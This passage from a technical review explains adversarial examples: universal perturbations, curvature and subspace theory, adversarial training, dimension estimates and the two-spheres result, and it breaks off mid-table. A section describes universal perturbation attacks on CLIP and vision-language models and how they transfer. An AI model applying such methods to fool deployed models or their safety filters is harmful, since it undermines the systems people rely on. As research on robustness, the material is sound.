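where δ is the small share of photographs on which the vector may fail, apart from any where the curvature condition itself does not hold. Stronger curvature makes the vector shorter. The normals no longer have to be aligned, since what the photographs share is the set of directions along which their boundaries bend.

The proof also implies that random vectors from the shared subspace should work, which makes the theory easy to test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 100 photographs to calculate the directions along which the boundary had the strongest positive curvature on average. The boundary was also positively curved along these directions near other photographs. Random vectors from the resulting subspace changed nearly 85 per cent of labels,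 although they were only a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images. Vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels. The 2016 algorithm changed a similar share of labels to the curvature method, but needed at least 2,000 photographs.

The evidence for larger networks is weaker. Cross-sections of CaffeNet's boundary were sharply curved in the direction of a universal perturbation and almost flat in random directions, which fits the theory. But the 85 per cent rate comes from a small network, so comparing it with the 38 per cent for CaffeNet would not show how much curvature adds to the rate.

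Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the boundary around CIFAR-10 photographs and found both positive and negative values at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, the average tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary mostly bends away from the photograph. The 2017 theory can still hold, because it needs only a few positively curved directions out of about 3,000, as long as they are the same for most photographs. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around each photograph separately and did not test whether different photographs share those directions.

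### When the shared directions disappear

Gupta and colleagues repeated the singular-value test on networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, using one-step attacks on individual images in place of exact normals. For a network with ordinary training, the singular values again fell quickly, and random vectors from the space spanned by the first five singular directions fooled the network on 36 per cent of images on average. For an adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and these vectors fooled it on only 1.7 per cent.

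The low rate alone would not prove that the second network's failures had become scattered, because adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by any means. Even a random vector from the best possible subspace might have failed. The slower decline of the singular values is better evidence because it depends on the directions of the attacks, not on their success. It suggests that a small shared subspace comes from ordinary training, not from the images or from neural networks in general.

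Gupta and colleagues also found points on the boundary between two digits, starting from many different images, and tested whether these points lay on one flat surface. They lay close to one for 38 of 81 boundaries in the ordinary network and for none in the adversarially trained network. Paiton and colleagues found, by contrast, that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, but they measured how much a boundary bends at a single point. Both results would be consistent with a boundary made of nearly flat pieces, each tilted differently, although the two teams used different images and networks. Such a boundary would also explain why, after adversarial training, one fixed step no longer crosses the boundary near most images.

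### Training against universal perturbations

Even if many failures share a direction, training the network on a few examples may not repair them all. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to each photograph with a probability of one half. They then ran their algorithm again on the retrained network. The new perturbation had a fooling rate of 76.2 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent before retraining. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0 per cent, and further rounds brought no improvement.

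When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the photographs, their algorithm produced a different perturbation each time, and any two of these were almost perpendicular. Their 2017 theory accounts for this variety, since most directions in the shared subspace should work as universal perturbations. This suggests why a network that has learned to resist ten of them remains vulnerable to others. Zhang and colleagues also blame the use of a fixed set of perturbations in training, since successful adversarial training creates new attacks as the network changes.

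Computing a new universal perturbation at every training step would take far too long, so later researchers used faster methods. In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) computed one perturbation for each group of up to 64 images. Shafahi and colleagues kept a single perturbation throughout training and updated it along with the network.

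Ordinary adversarial training, with a separate attack on each image, should also protect against universal perturbations of the same size. Writing L for the network's loss, Mummadi and colleagues express the relation as

max over v of E[L(x + v)] ≤ E[max over v of L(x + v)]

The attacker on the left must choose one v for all images, while the attacker on the right can choose a new v for each image and so can do at least as much damage. But training against the stronger attacker reduces accuracy on unaltered images more than training against the weaker one.

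Mummadi and colleagues measured how large a universal perturbation had to be to make a network misclassify 75 per cent of images. On CIFAR-10, their training method raised the required change per pixel value from about 15 to 44, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93 to 90 per cent. On 200 classes from ImageNet, the required change rose from about 8 to 26, and accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. Perturbations of that size are plainly visible. On CIFAR-10, the 2016 repair gave a worse combination of accuracy and protection than their method, and each pass through the data took about 16 times as long.

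Shafahi and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changing by more than 8. The table shows the accuracy of each network.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under a universal perturbation | Under separate attacks on each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Against universal perturbations | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Against separate attacks | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

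Training against universal perturbations removed nearly all the failures that one fixed change could cause, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But an attacker who chose a separate change for each image could still make the network fail on 83 per cent of them. Most of the remaining failures therefore depend on the individual image.

The network trained against separate attacks on each image helps to interpret the MNIST result. Such attacks still cut its accuracy from 87 to 46 per cent, but the best universal perturbation that Shafahi and colleagues found lowered it by only about one point. Failures within the size limit had become fewer but were still plentiful, and those that remained had little in common.

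The repair was less complete on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, under a universal perturbation from 3.9 to 42.0 per cent, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 56.4 to 49.5 per cent.

Mummadi and colleagues suggest why protection against universal perturbations carries over only partly to attacks made for a single image. A single-image attack can erase what is already there, for instance by weakening the edges of a window. A universal perturbation has to work on images the attacker has never seen, so it can only add a pattern. A network that has learned to ignore added patterns can still misclassify an image when the features it usually relies on are erased.

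### Vision-language models

Universal perturbations also work on newer models that combine images with text. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked versions of CLIP, which many vision-language models use to process images. They computed one perturbation using a pool of 64 CLIP models, choosing 16 at each step and favouring those that the perturbation had fooled least so far. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 12.

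They then added the resulting perturbation to images from eight collections and tested it on nine CLIP models outside the pool. On average, accuracy fell by 75.6 per cent of its original value. With a pool of 16 models the drop was 69.2 per cent, and with a single model it was 48.4 per cent. This suggests that some of the directions a perturbation exploits in one CLIP model are specific to that model, but that the whole family shares enough of them for an attacker to find the shared ones by averaging over many models.

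The effect was weaker and varied more across four complete vision-language models, which answer in ordinary language. A standard measure of caption quality for everyday scenes fell by 64 per cent for BLIP2 but only 29 per cent for MiniGPT-4. On one set of questions about photographs, MiniGPT-4 lost 4 per cent of its accuracy. All four models were about two years old at the time, so these figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

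Many universal perturbations look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering, but CLIP models associate them with unrelated things such as cheese, so a person who tried to describe the weakness by looking at the pattern would describe it wrongly. Perturbations computed from models trained on aerial and satellite images resemble such images. This fits an explanation that Zhang and colleagues give alongside the geometric one, that a universal perturbation contains features the network has learned to respond to, strong enough to outweigh the photograph. The two explanations are compatible, since a feature that the network responds to, whatever the image, would give the boundaries near different images a common direction.

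Attacks published in 2026 extend the idea to other kinds of input. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs a fixed change to the image with a fixed replacement word in the text, and *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines an image perturbation with a change to the prompt. *LAMP* (2026) covers tasks with several images and describes the use of universal perturbations on multimodal language models as still limited. A successful attack of this kind proves that a model has at least one shared direction of failure. Researchers would need something like the singular-value analysis to estimate how many it has.

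Failures caused by different pixel changes in each image may still have something in common inside the model. Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, computed a separate perturbation for each of 100 photographs on Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They compared the altered representations with the directions that each layer shrinks most, along which information is largely lost. The attacks tended to push representations towards those directions even though nothing in the procedure required it. Making this an explicit aim strengthened the attack on all three models. The gain was largest on Qwen2.5-VL, which has the highest share of such directions, and very small on Gemma-3, which has the lowest. Three models are too few to establish a link between that share and the gain. A large set of strongly shrunken directions would also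 be a much looser kind of cluster than the subspace proposed in 2016.

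## How many dimensions adversarial examples span

A universal perturbation exploits a direction that leads to errors on many photographs. Around any single photograph, other directions usually lead to errors too, and their number affects how easily a tester can map the nearby failures. Estimates for small images range from about 15 dimensions to more than 3,000, mostly because researchers differed in how far they let an attacker alter an image and in what they counted.

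### Directions around one input

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the directions in which a step of limited length makes a network misclassify an image. The directions had to be at right angles to each other, so that none was a mixture of the rest. They span the image's adversarial subspace.

The method relies on the gradient g, which lists how fast the network's loss rises as each pixel value increases. The gradient points in the direction in input space in which the loss rises most steeply. A short step r raises the loss by about r·g, so only the part of the step along the gradient counts. A step at a wide angle to the gradient can still cause an error if it is long enough.

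A short lemma gives the number of perpendicular directions that are good enough. Suppose that k vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, and that each must have a component of at least α along the gradient, where α lies between 0 and 1. In an input space with d dimensions, the largest possible k is

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof rests on Pythagoras's theorem. If an arrow has length 1, its squared components along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. With k components of at least α each, kα² cannot exceed 1, so k cannot exceed 1/α². To reach that limit, turn the k directions together until the gradient runs along the diagonal between them. Each direction then has a component of 1/√k, which is at least α.

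The value of α depends on the attacker's budget. Let ε be the longest step allowed and γ the rise in loss that causes an error. A step of length ε in the direction u raises the loss by about ε(u·g), which must be at least γ. Dividing by ε‖g‖ gives

u·g/‖g‖ ≥ α, with α = γ/(ε‖g‖)

The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would mean that a larger budget gives the attacker fewer directions. Since γ/‖g‖ is the shortest step that causes an error, α is that step divided by the budget. An attacker whose budget is five times the shortest step has α = 0.2 and therefore 25 directions, and one whose budget is ten times the shortest step has 100.

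The same count applies to the simplest possible classifier, which has a single flat decision boundary. At α = 0.2, the method would find 25 perpendicular directions, each about 78 degrees from the gradient, even though the position of that one boundary explains every error it causes near the image. A high count therefore doesn't prove that a model has many separate weaknesses.

### Counts for trained networks

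Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to pairs of networks that classify MNIST digits. They looked for directions that fooled one network, the source, and checked which of them also fooled the other, the target. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and steps could be up to 5 long, which is a generous limit. In another of their experiments, changes of length 4 left a faint second digit in the image, although people could still easily read the first.

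| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The counts are averages over many images, and for the most vulnerable images the fully connected source had more than 200 directions. The random points are steps of length 5 drawn from the space that the directions span. Since nearly all of them fooled the fully connected networks, the failures around a digit seem to fill a continuous region rather than isolated spots. If the boundary were flat, only steps that add the directions together would fool the networks, because subtracting the directions leads away from the boundary.

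In the pair of convolutional models, which process images with small filters, random points fooled the target 63 per cent of the time, even though only about two of the 15 directions fooled it on their own. The lemma may explain this, because an equal mixture of all the directions points straight along the gradient even if each one is only just good enough by itself.

The counts also depend on the search method. A search based on convex optimisation found only 2.58 directions on the fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred, and a method that took the curvature of the loss into account found just one. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a different task, detecting malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. For each app, they found an average of 42 separate groups of up to ten features that changed the answer when flipped, and 22 of these groups transferred. Flipping ten features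 at random caused no more errors than usual, so a random direction was usually harmless even though many harmful ones existed.

### The distance between two models' boundaries

If two models share many directions of failure, their decision boundaries should lie close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between boundaries by moving away from each test image in a straight line and noting where each model's answer changed. They did this along three lines per image, towards the nearest test image of another class, towards an adversarial example and towards a random input that the model put in another class.

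For two ordinary neural networks trained on MNIST, the first network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries along that line was only 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A step of about 2.27 would then cross both boundaries on average, which is less than half the budget of 5.

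The gap was also smaller than the distance to the boundary for most other pairs of models, in all three directions, even when one model was a simple linear classifier and the other a neural network. The main exception was that gaps were much larger along adversarial directions computed on a support vector machine, another older type of classifier, probably because of how it handled the ten digits. So on this task, a tester who has found one model's boundary usually knows roughly where to look for another's.

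### Attacks confined to a random subspace

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs, restricting the changes to each one to a random subspace. The attack's success rate on a standard classifier dropped significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10 per cent of the dimensions. Freezing a randomly chosen majority of the pixel values would therefore give little protection.

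A larger budget makes up for a smaller subspace. If n is the number of dimensions in the input space and d the number in the subspace, success depends almost entirely on the single quantity

ε × (d/n)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where p sets how the budget ε measures the size of a change. For p = 2, the size is the length of the change. For p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single value. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the length, or 100 times the change per value, to do equally well. Godfrey and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though it partly broke down for p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all changes.

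The formula follows even from a single flat boundary, so it doesn't prove that adversarial directions are everywhere. On average, a random subspace contains about √(d/n) of the gradient's length, so an attacker confined to it needs a step √(n/d) times as long. The experiment shows that an attacker can reach a network's failures from nearly any large set of dimensions, but it doesn't show whether those failures have one cause or thousands.

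### Dimension as a warning sign

Perhaps adversarial examples could be recognised by the dimension of their surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, based such a test on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If data fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵐ. Doubling the distance brings in four times as many neighbours on a surface and eight times as many in a solid. The local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, of a point estimates this exponent from its k nearest neighbours:

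LID = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/rₖ) ]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₖ is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a normal point and an adversarial point that each had 50 neighbours at the same average distance, but the normal point had an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point had an LID of 4.36.

They expected this difference because natural images seem to lie on surfaces with few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push an image off its surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several surfaces and lie in many directions. The measure, applied to the representations in a network's layers, gave higher values for adversarial examples from five kinds of attack, and the difference grew in the deeper layers. A detector based on these values generally did better than several earlier ones.

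If every adversarial example had a high LID, a single rule could pick them all out, however scattered they were in input space. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) showed that how well such a rule works depends on the attack. The researchers varied an attack's confidence setting, which determines how far past the boundary it pushes an image. When they trained and tested the detector on the same standard attack at the same setting, it caught 89 per cent of the CIFAR-10 examples at the lowest setting but only 40 per cent at the highest. When they trained it on a mixture of settings, it caught less than 45 per cent of the examples from every attack they tried.

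Examples made on a different network were also hard to detect. On MNIST, the strongest of these cut the target's accuracy to below 2 per cent, and the detector caught only 31 per cent of them. Lu and colleagues conclude that LID has a limited ability to characterise adversarial subspaces. It seems to work best on examples that have only just crossed the boundary, which are a small part of the failure set.

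### The space around natural images

The idea that natural images lie on low-dimensional surfaces also suggests why adversarial examples exist. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) focuses on codimension, the number of dimensions in the input space minus the number in the surface. If the natural images of a class form a 20-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, the codimension is 3,052. A network can classify everything on the surface correctly, but there are still 3,052 independent directions leading off it into regions where the network has seen no examples.

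To resist every attack of length ε, the network must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has as many dimensions as the input space. Adversarial training works with balls around individual training examples, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the share of the tube that these balls cover approaches zero as the codimension grows. For a flat two-dimensional surface in d dimensions, if the training examples form a grid just dense enough for their balls to cover the surface, the balls fill at most π/d of the tube. That is about 3 per cent in 100 dimensions and about 0.1 per cent in 3,072.

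The theorem doesn't prove that adversarial training must fail, because a network may also classify points outside the balls correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to tell apart two circles, one inside the other. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the researchers added dimensions in which the circles had no extent. With two parallel planes instead of circles, even networks with adversarial training became easier to fool as the codimension grew.

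The same attacks had almost no effect on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The comparison favoured this classifier because the attacks targeted the networks, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that it is robust if the training examples are dense enough. Extra dimensions therefore make failures possible, but whether a model fails there depends on how it learns.

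They also report that the attacks pointed almost straight off the circles. With one direction off the circle, 88 per cent of perturbations were within 10 degrees of it, compared with the 11 per cent expected from random directions. With 500 directions off the circle, the figure was 93 per cent, but that is weak evidence because practically every random direction in so many dimensions also points almost straight off the circle.

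### Everything the network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, removed the limit on the attacker's step. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the perceptual manifold of that class. For a class c, such as "cat", it is

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

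where D is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x. The set includes the cat photographs that the network recognises with this confidence. It also includes images that look to people like coloured noise, and these belong to the failure set if the correct response to noise is to be unsure.

To sample the set, they started from an image of random noise, with every pixel value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They changed the image step by step in the direction that most increased the probability of "cat", resetting any value that left the permitted range. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9, then began again with new noise, up to a million times.

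They estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio looks at how the samples vary around their average image. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along one is unrelated to variation along any other, it equals

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is the same along all of them.

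The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a region with d dimensions, the share of samples whose second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ. When d is large, the two distances are therefore almost always nearly equal. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so it gives only a lower bound for the networks.

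| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| One class of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| One class of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one type of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| Images that CLIP matches to a short description | over 135,000 of 150,528 | at least 3,450 |

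A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required an image to match a description about twice as closely as natural images usually do. The images that met this requirement still looked like noise, and their dimension was about the same whether the description was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

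Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they argue that networks assign to each class exponentially many images that people would not put there. They call this mismatch exponential misalignment and propose it as the origin of adversarial examples. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog or an aeroplane must lie close to it.

### How close is the nearest "cat"?

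Salvatore and colleagues worked out the argument for a simplified case. The class region is a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The 6 in the first term appears because two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. A large enough ellipsoid contains a point that matches the image along all of its own d directions, so only the other D − d contribute to the distance.

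With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which is almost the 512 that separates two random images. With d = 3,060, the first term is 12/6, or 2. The second term covers the distance that remains when the ellipsoid is too small to reach the image. It relies on concentration of measure, which here means that random vectors in many dimensions all have nearly the same length.

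The second term matters more than the argument suggests. In a simulation with ellipsoids of roughly the volume estimated for a standard network's region, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50, not to 2. A common limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which corresponds to a squared length of at most 3. The simulated region had every dimension, but such an attack could not reach it from a typical random image, so a class region has to be large as well as high-dimensional to be close to everything.

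The researchers measured the distance directly for 18 real CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. The networks' robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under attacks within the limit of 8, ranged from zero to over 70 per cent. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, which were farther from random noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest. When the search for the "truck" region started from photographs instead of noise, the distances were only slightly shorter.

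In the most robust networks, some samples began to resemble the class. A network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from regions with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy produced only noise, and its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 to 3,016. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance. ImageNet networks followed the same trend, and recognisable textures and object parts appeared in the lower-dimensional regions.

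### What the sampling contributes

The participation ratio of 3,060 may reflect the starting noise more than the network. Each sample begins as noise and changes only until the network is confident enough. A small change is enough for a standard network, so the finished image is still mostly noise. Leaving the noise unchanged would have given nearly the same participation ratios. For N images of pure noise with D values each, the ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). That is 3,063 for a million images with 3,072 values each, and about 130,800 for a million ImageNet-sized images, which is close to the reported figure for the standard ImageNet network.

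The short move still shows that almost any noise image is close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat. But the dimension then adds little information beyond the distance. When the region is farther away, as in robust networks, the procedure has to change the noise more, and if it makes similar changes to every sample, the participation ratio falls. The method itself therefore produces some of the correlation between dimension and distance, and that correlation can't show that high dimension causes the vulnerability.

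*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier method that starts from a training photograph of another class instead of from noise. The method chooses a random subspace through the photograph and searches within it for an image that the network would assign to the target class. The fewer dimensions the subspace needs for the search to succeed reliably, the more dimensions the class region must have. With a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, the estimates for a standard CIFAR-10 network were all above 3,000 dimensions, so the high dimension is not just a product of starting from noise. Such high estimates are unsurprising, because a class region behind one flat boundary would score almost the maximum on this test. Nearly every straight line through the photograph eventually crosses such a boundary.

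The two studies differ on what a lower dimension means. Fort and colleagues (2022) found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions coped better with random noise and with 15 kinds of image corruption. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which learn nothing that applies to new images, had lower-dimensional regions than normally trained networks. The two studies' results can both hold, because the 2022 study tested random damage and the 2026 study tested deliberate attacks, largely on networks trained to resist them. But a lower dimension alone does not make a network see as people do.

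Estimates for natural photographs also vary with the method. For a single CIFAR-10 class, Fort and colleagues obtained 4.5, 98 and 260 from three measures. They call the last a participation ratio, but Salvatore and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 10. The formula given above can't produce 260, because the 98 is the number of directions that hold 90 per cent of the variance, which limits the formula's result to at most about 121. The discrepancy matters because if 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural photographs.

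A more basic problem is that the network's samples can be any images it accepts, while the human samples are photographs from a dataset, which are only some of the images people would accept. A person would still see a cat in a cat photograph with faint noise added, whichever of the 3,072 pixel values the noise changed. So the set of images that people call cats also extends in every dimension, although not very far in most of them. Sampling it the same way as the network's set would require asking people about millions of images close to noise.

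The participation ratio also cannot show whether the confident errors form one solid region or many scattered specks. It measures how widely the samples spread, so a few thousand isolated points placed evenly around the space could score nearly 3,072. The nearest-neighbour estimate cannot show this either. It uses smaller distances, but with a million samples in thousands of dimensions, even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

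### From 25 directions to 3,072

The low and high figures are compatible, and a single flat boundary is enough to produce both. Suppose that it lies at a distance of 1 from an image with 3,072 pixel values, and that the network is wrong everywhere beyond it. The lemma then gives these counts:

| Longest step allowed | Perpendicular directions that reach the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 |
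| 10 | 100 |
| 56 or more | 3,072 |

The failure set has the same 3,072 dimensions in every row, and only the attacker's reach changes. Tramèr and colleagues counted the directions that lead to failures within a fixed reach of one image, whereas Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of a whole region with no limit on distance. In this example, a tester could describe all the failures with one direction and one distance.

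Real boundaries are more complicated, and these counts don't measure how much more. To measure that, a tester would have to compare the boundary near many inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did when looking for the subspace behind universal perturbations.

Within a small budget, mapping the failures around one input looks feasible. The MNIST results suggest that these failures form a continuous region, so a tester can use one to find others. A patch that blocks only the direction the tester found would leave dozens of perpendicular directions open. The patch has to move the model's decision boundary, which would close many of these directions at once.

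Without a budget, nobody can list the failures or confine them to a few dimensions that a filter could remove. A developer could try instead to describe natural images, which vary mainly along a few dozen directions, and reject everything else. But the filter would have to accept new photographs while rejecting altered copies in which no pixel value has changed by more than 8. The LID detector was designed to tell these apart, and it missed most of the stronger attacks.

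## Errors too rare for random testing to find

A model can pass twenty million random tests and still fail on inputs very close to the ones it passed, because in a space with many dimensions, the failures can take up almost no volume and yet lie near almost every point. The clearest demonstration comes from an artificial task involving two spheres.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which. The two spheres are equally likely, and so are all the points on each.

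"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. The paper then searched for errors by starting from random points and moving each one along its sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, the errors this search found were on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Since the search never left the spheres, a random test could in principle have drawn any of these errors. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors once training had finished.

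A simpler network shows how such errors arise. It rotates the input, squares the resulting coordinates z₁ to z₅₀₀ and puts the point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the α are coefficients that depend on the trained weights. The network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at no more than about 10⁻¹¹. Yet well over half of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. At a random point, no coordinate is much larger than the rest, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the faulty ones cancel out. An attacker can cause an error on the inner sphere by shifting the point towards the directions whose coefficients are too large. When the supply of training points was unlimited, the same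 network got every coefficient right.

### Why rare errors are close to everything

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate alone. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of one in a million, this value is 4.75. In 500 dimensions, the distance is therefore 4.75/√500, or 0.21.

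The number comes from a case in which all the errors lie in one cap, a round region centred on the pole where the first coordinate is 1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size, and its distribution is close to normal. Only one point in a million has a first coordinate above 0.21, which is 4.75 times that size, so the cap beyond 0.21 covers a millionth of the sphere. But nearly all points have a first coordinate close to zero, so they are only about 0.21 from the cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap with the same share of the surface would be a dot, on average 1.33 from a random point.

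The bound covers every other arrangement too, because a single cap keeps the errors as far as possible from typical points. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the rule that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) states that, among all sets of a given size on the sphere, the cap has the fewest points within a given distance. Scattering the same errors therefore brings them nearer to typical points, as these approximate figures for 500 dimensions show.

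| Arrangement of errors that fill a millionth of the sphere | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| One cap | 0.21 |
| Two equal caps on opposite sides | 0.18 |
| 1,000 equal caps placed at random | 0.12 |

A tester who finds an error near every input therefore cannot conclude that the model's errors are scattered, because errors clustered in a single cap would also be near every input. The arrangement still matters for repair, since one rule could remove errors in a single cap but not errors spread across a thousand caps.

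Gilmer and colleagues tested how close real networks come to the bound by training 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, on training sets of different sizes. At every stage where they could measure the error rate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum. This suggests that the errors were not finely scattered, but it does not show that they formed a single cap, because two opposite caps would give nearly the same distance. The comparison left out the network that passed 20 million tests, because it made too few errors for its error rate to be measured. Since it classified 10 million points on the inner sphere correctly, its error rate there is probably below about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the average distance to a single cap would be about 0.22. The average distance to the network's errors was 0.18, so they were probably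 somewhat more spread out than a single cap.

On the spheres, a model can move its errors much further away only by making far fewer of them. Doubling the distance from 0.21 to 0.42 would require reducing the error rate from one in a million to less than one in 10²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack, after training on a modest amount of data. It uses the fact that two random points on the same sphere are nearly always about √2 times the radius apart. So the geometry doesn't force a model to make errors, but it limits how far away they can be if the model makes any.

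### Does the argument apply to natural images?

The argument is weaker for natural images because they are not spread evenly in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by drawing a flat boundary across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The region beyond the boundary held 1 per cent of the images, and the average distance to it was 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Given how the digits are distributed, the errors could have been about five times as far away, so they must be close for some other reason. This is consistent with the results of adversarial training, which has made networks harder to attack without lowering their ordinary error rate.

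Other theorems reach different conclusions about natural data because their assumptions differ. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable when the data are spread out enough, for instance evenly over all possible pixel values. It also cites a proof that they are avoidable if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the input space. Photographs of one class vary mainly along a few dozen directions, so the second assumption looks more realistic for them.

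The sphere theorem also covers only errors on inputs that can occur naturally. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that adversarial examples lie just off the surface that natural images occupy. If so, these errors add nothing to the error rate on natural images, and the theorem doesn't limit their distance from those images. A network could then classify every natural image correctly and still fail on inputs very close to each one.

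### Random noise and chosen changes

Testers sometimes check a classifier's stability by adding random noise to its inputs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared this check with a deliberate attack in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. For three collections of small images, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes. They also tested two standard ImageNet networks. They attacked each image by searching for a small change that fooled the network. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large. The table shows the results on test images. For the small images, it gives the median over pairs of classes.

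| Images | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
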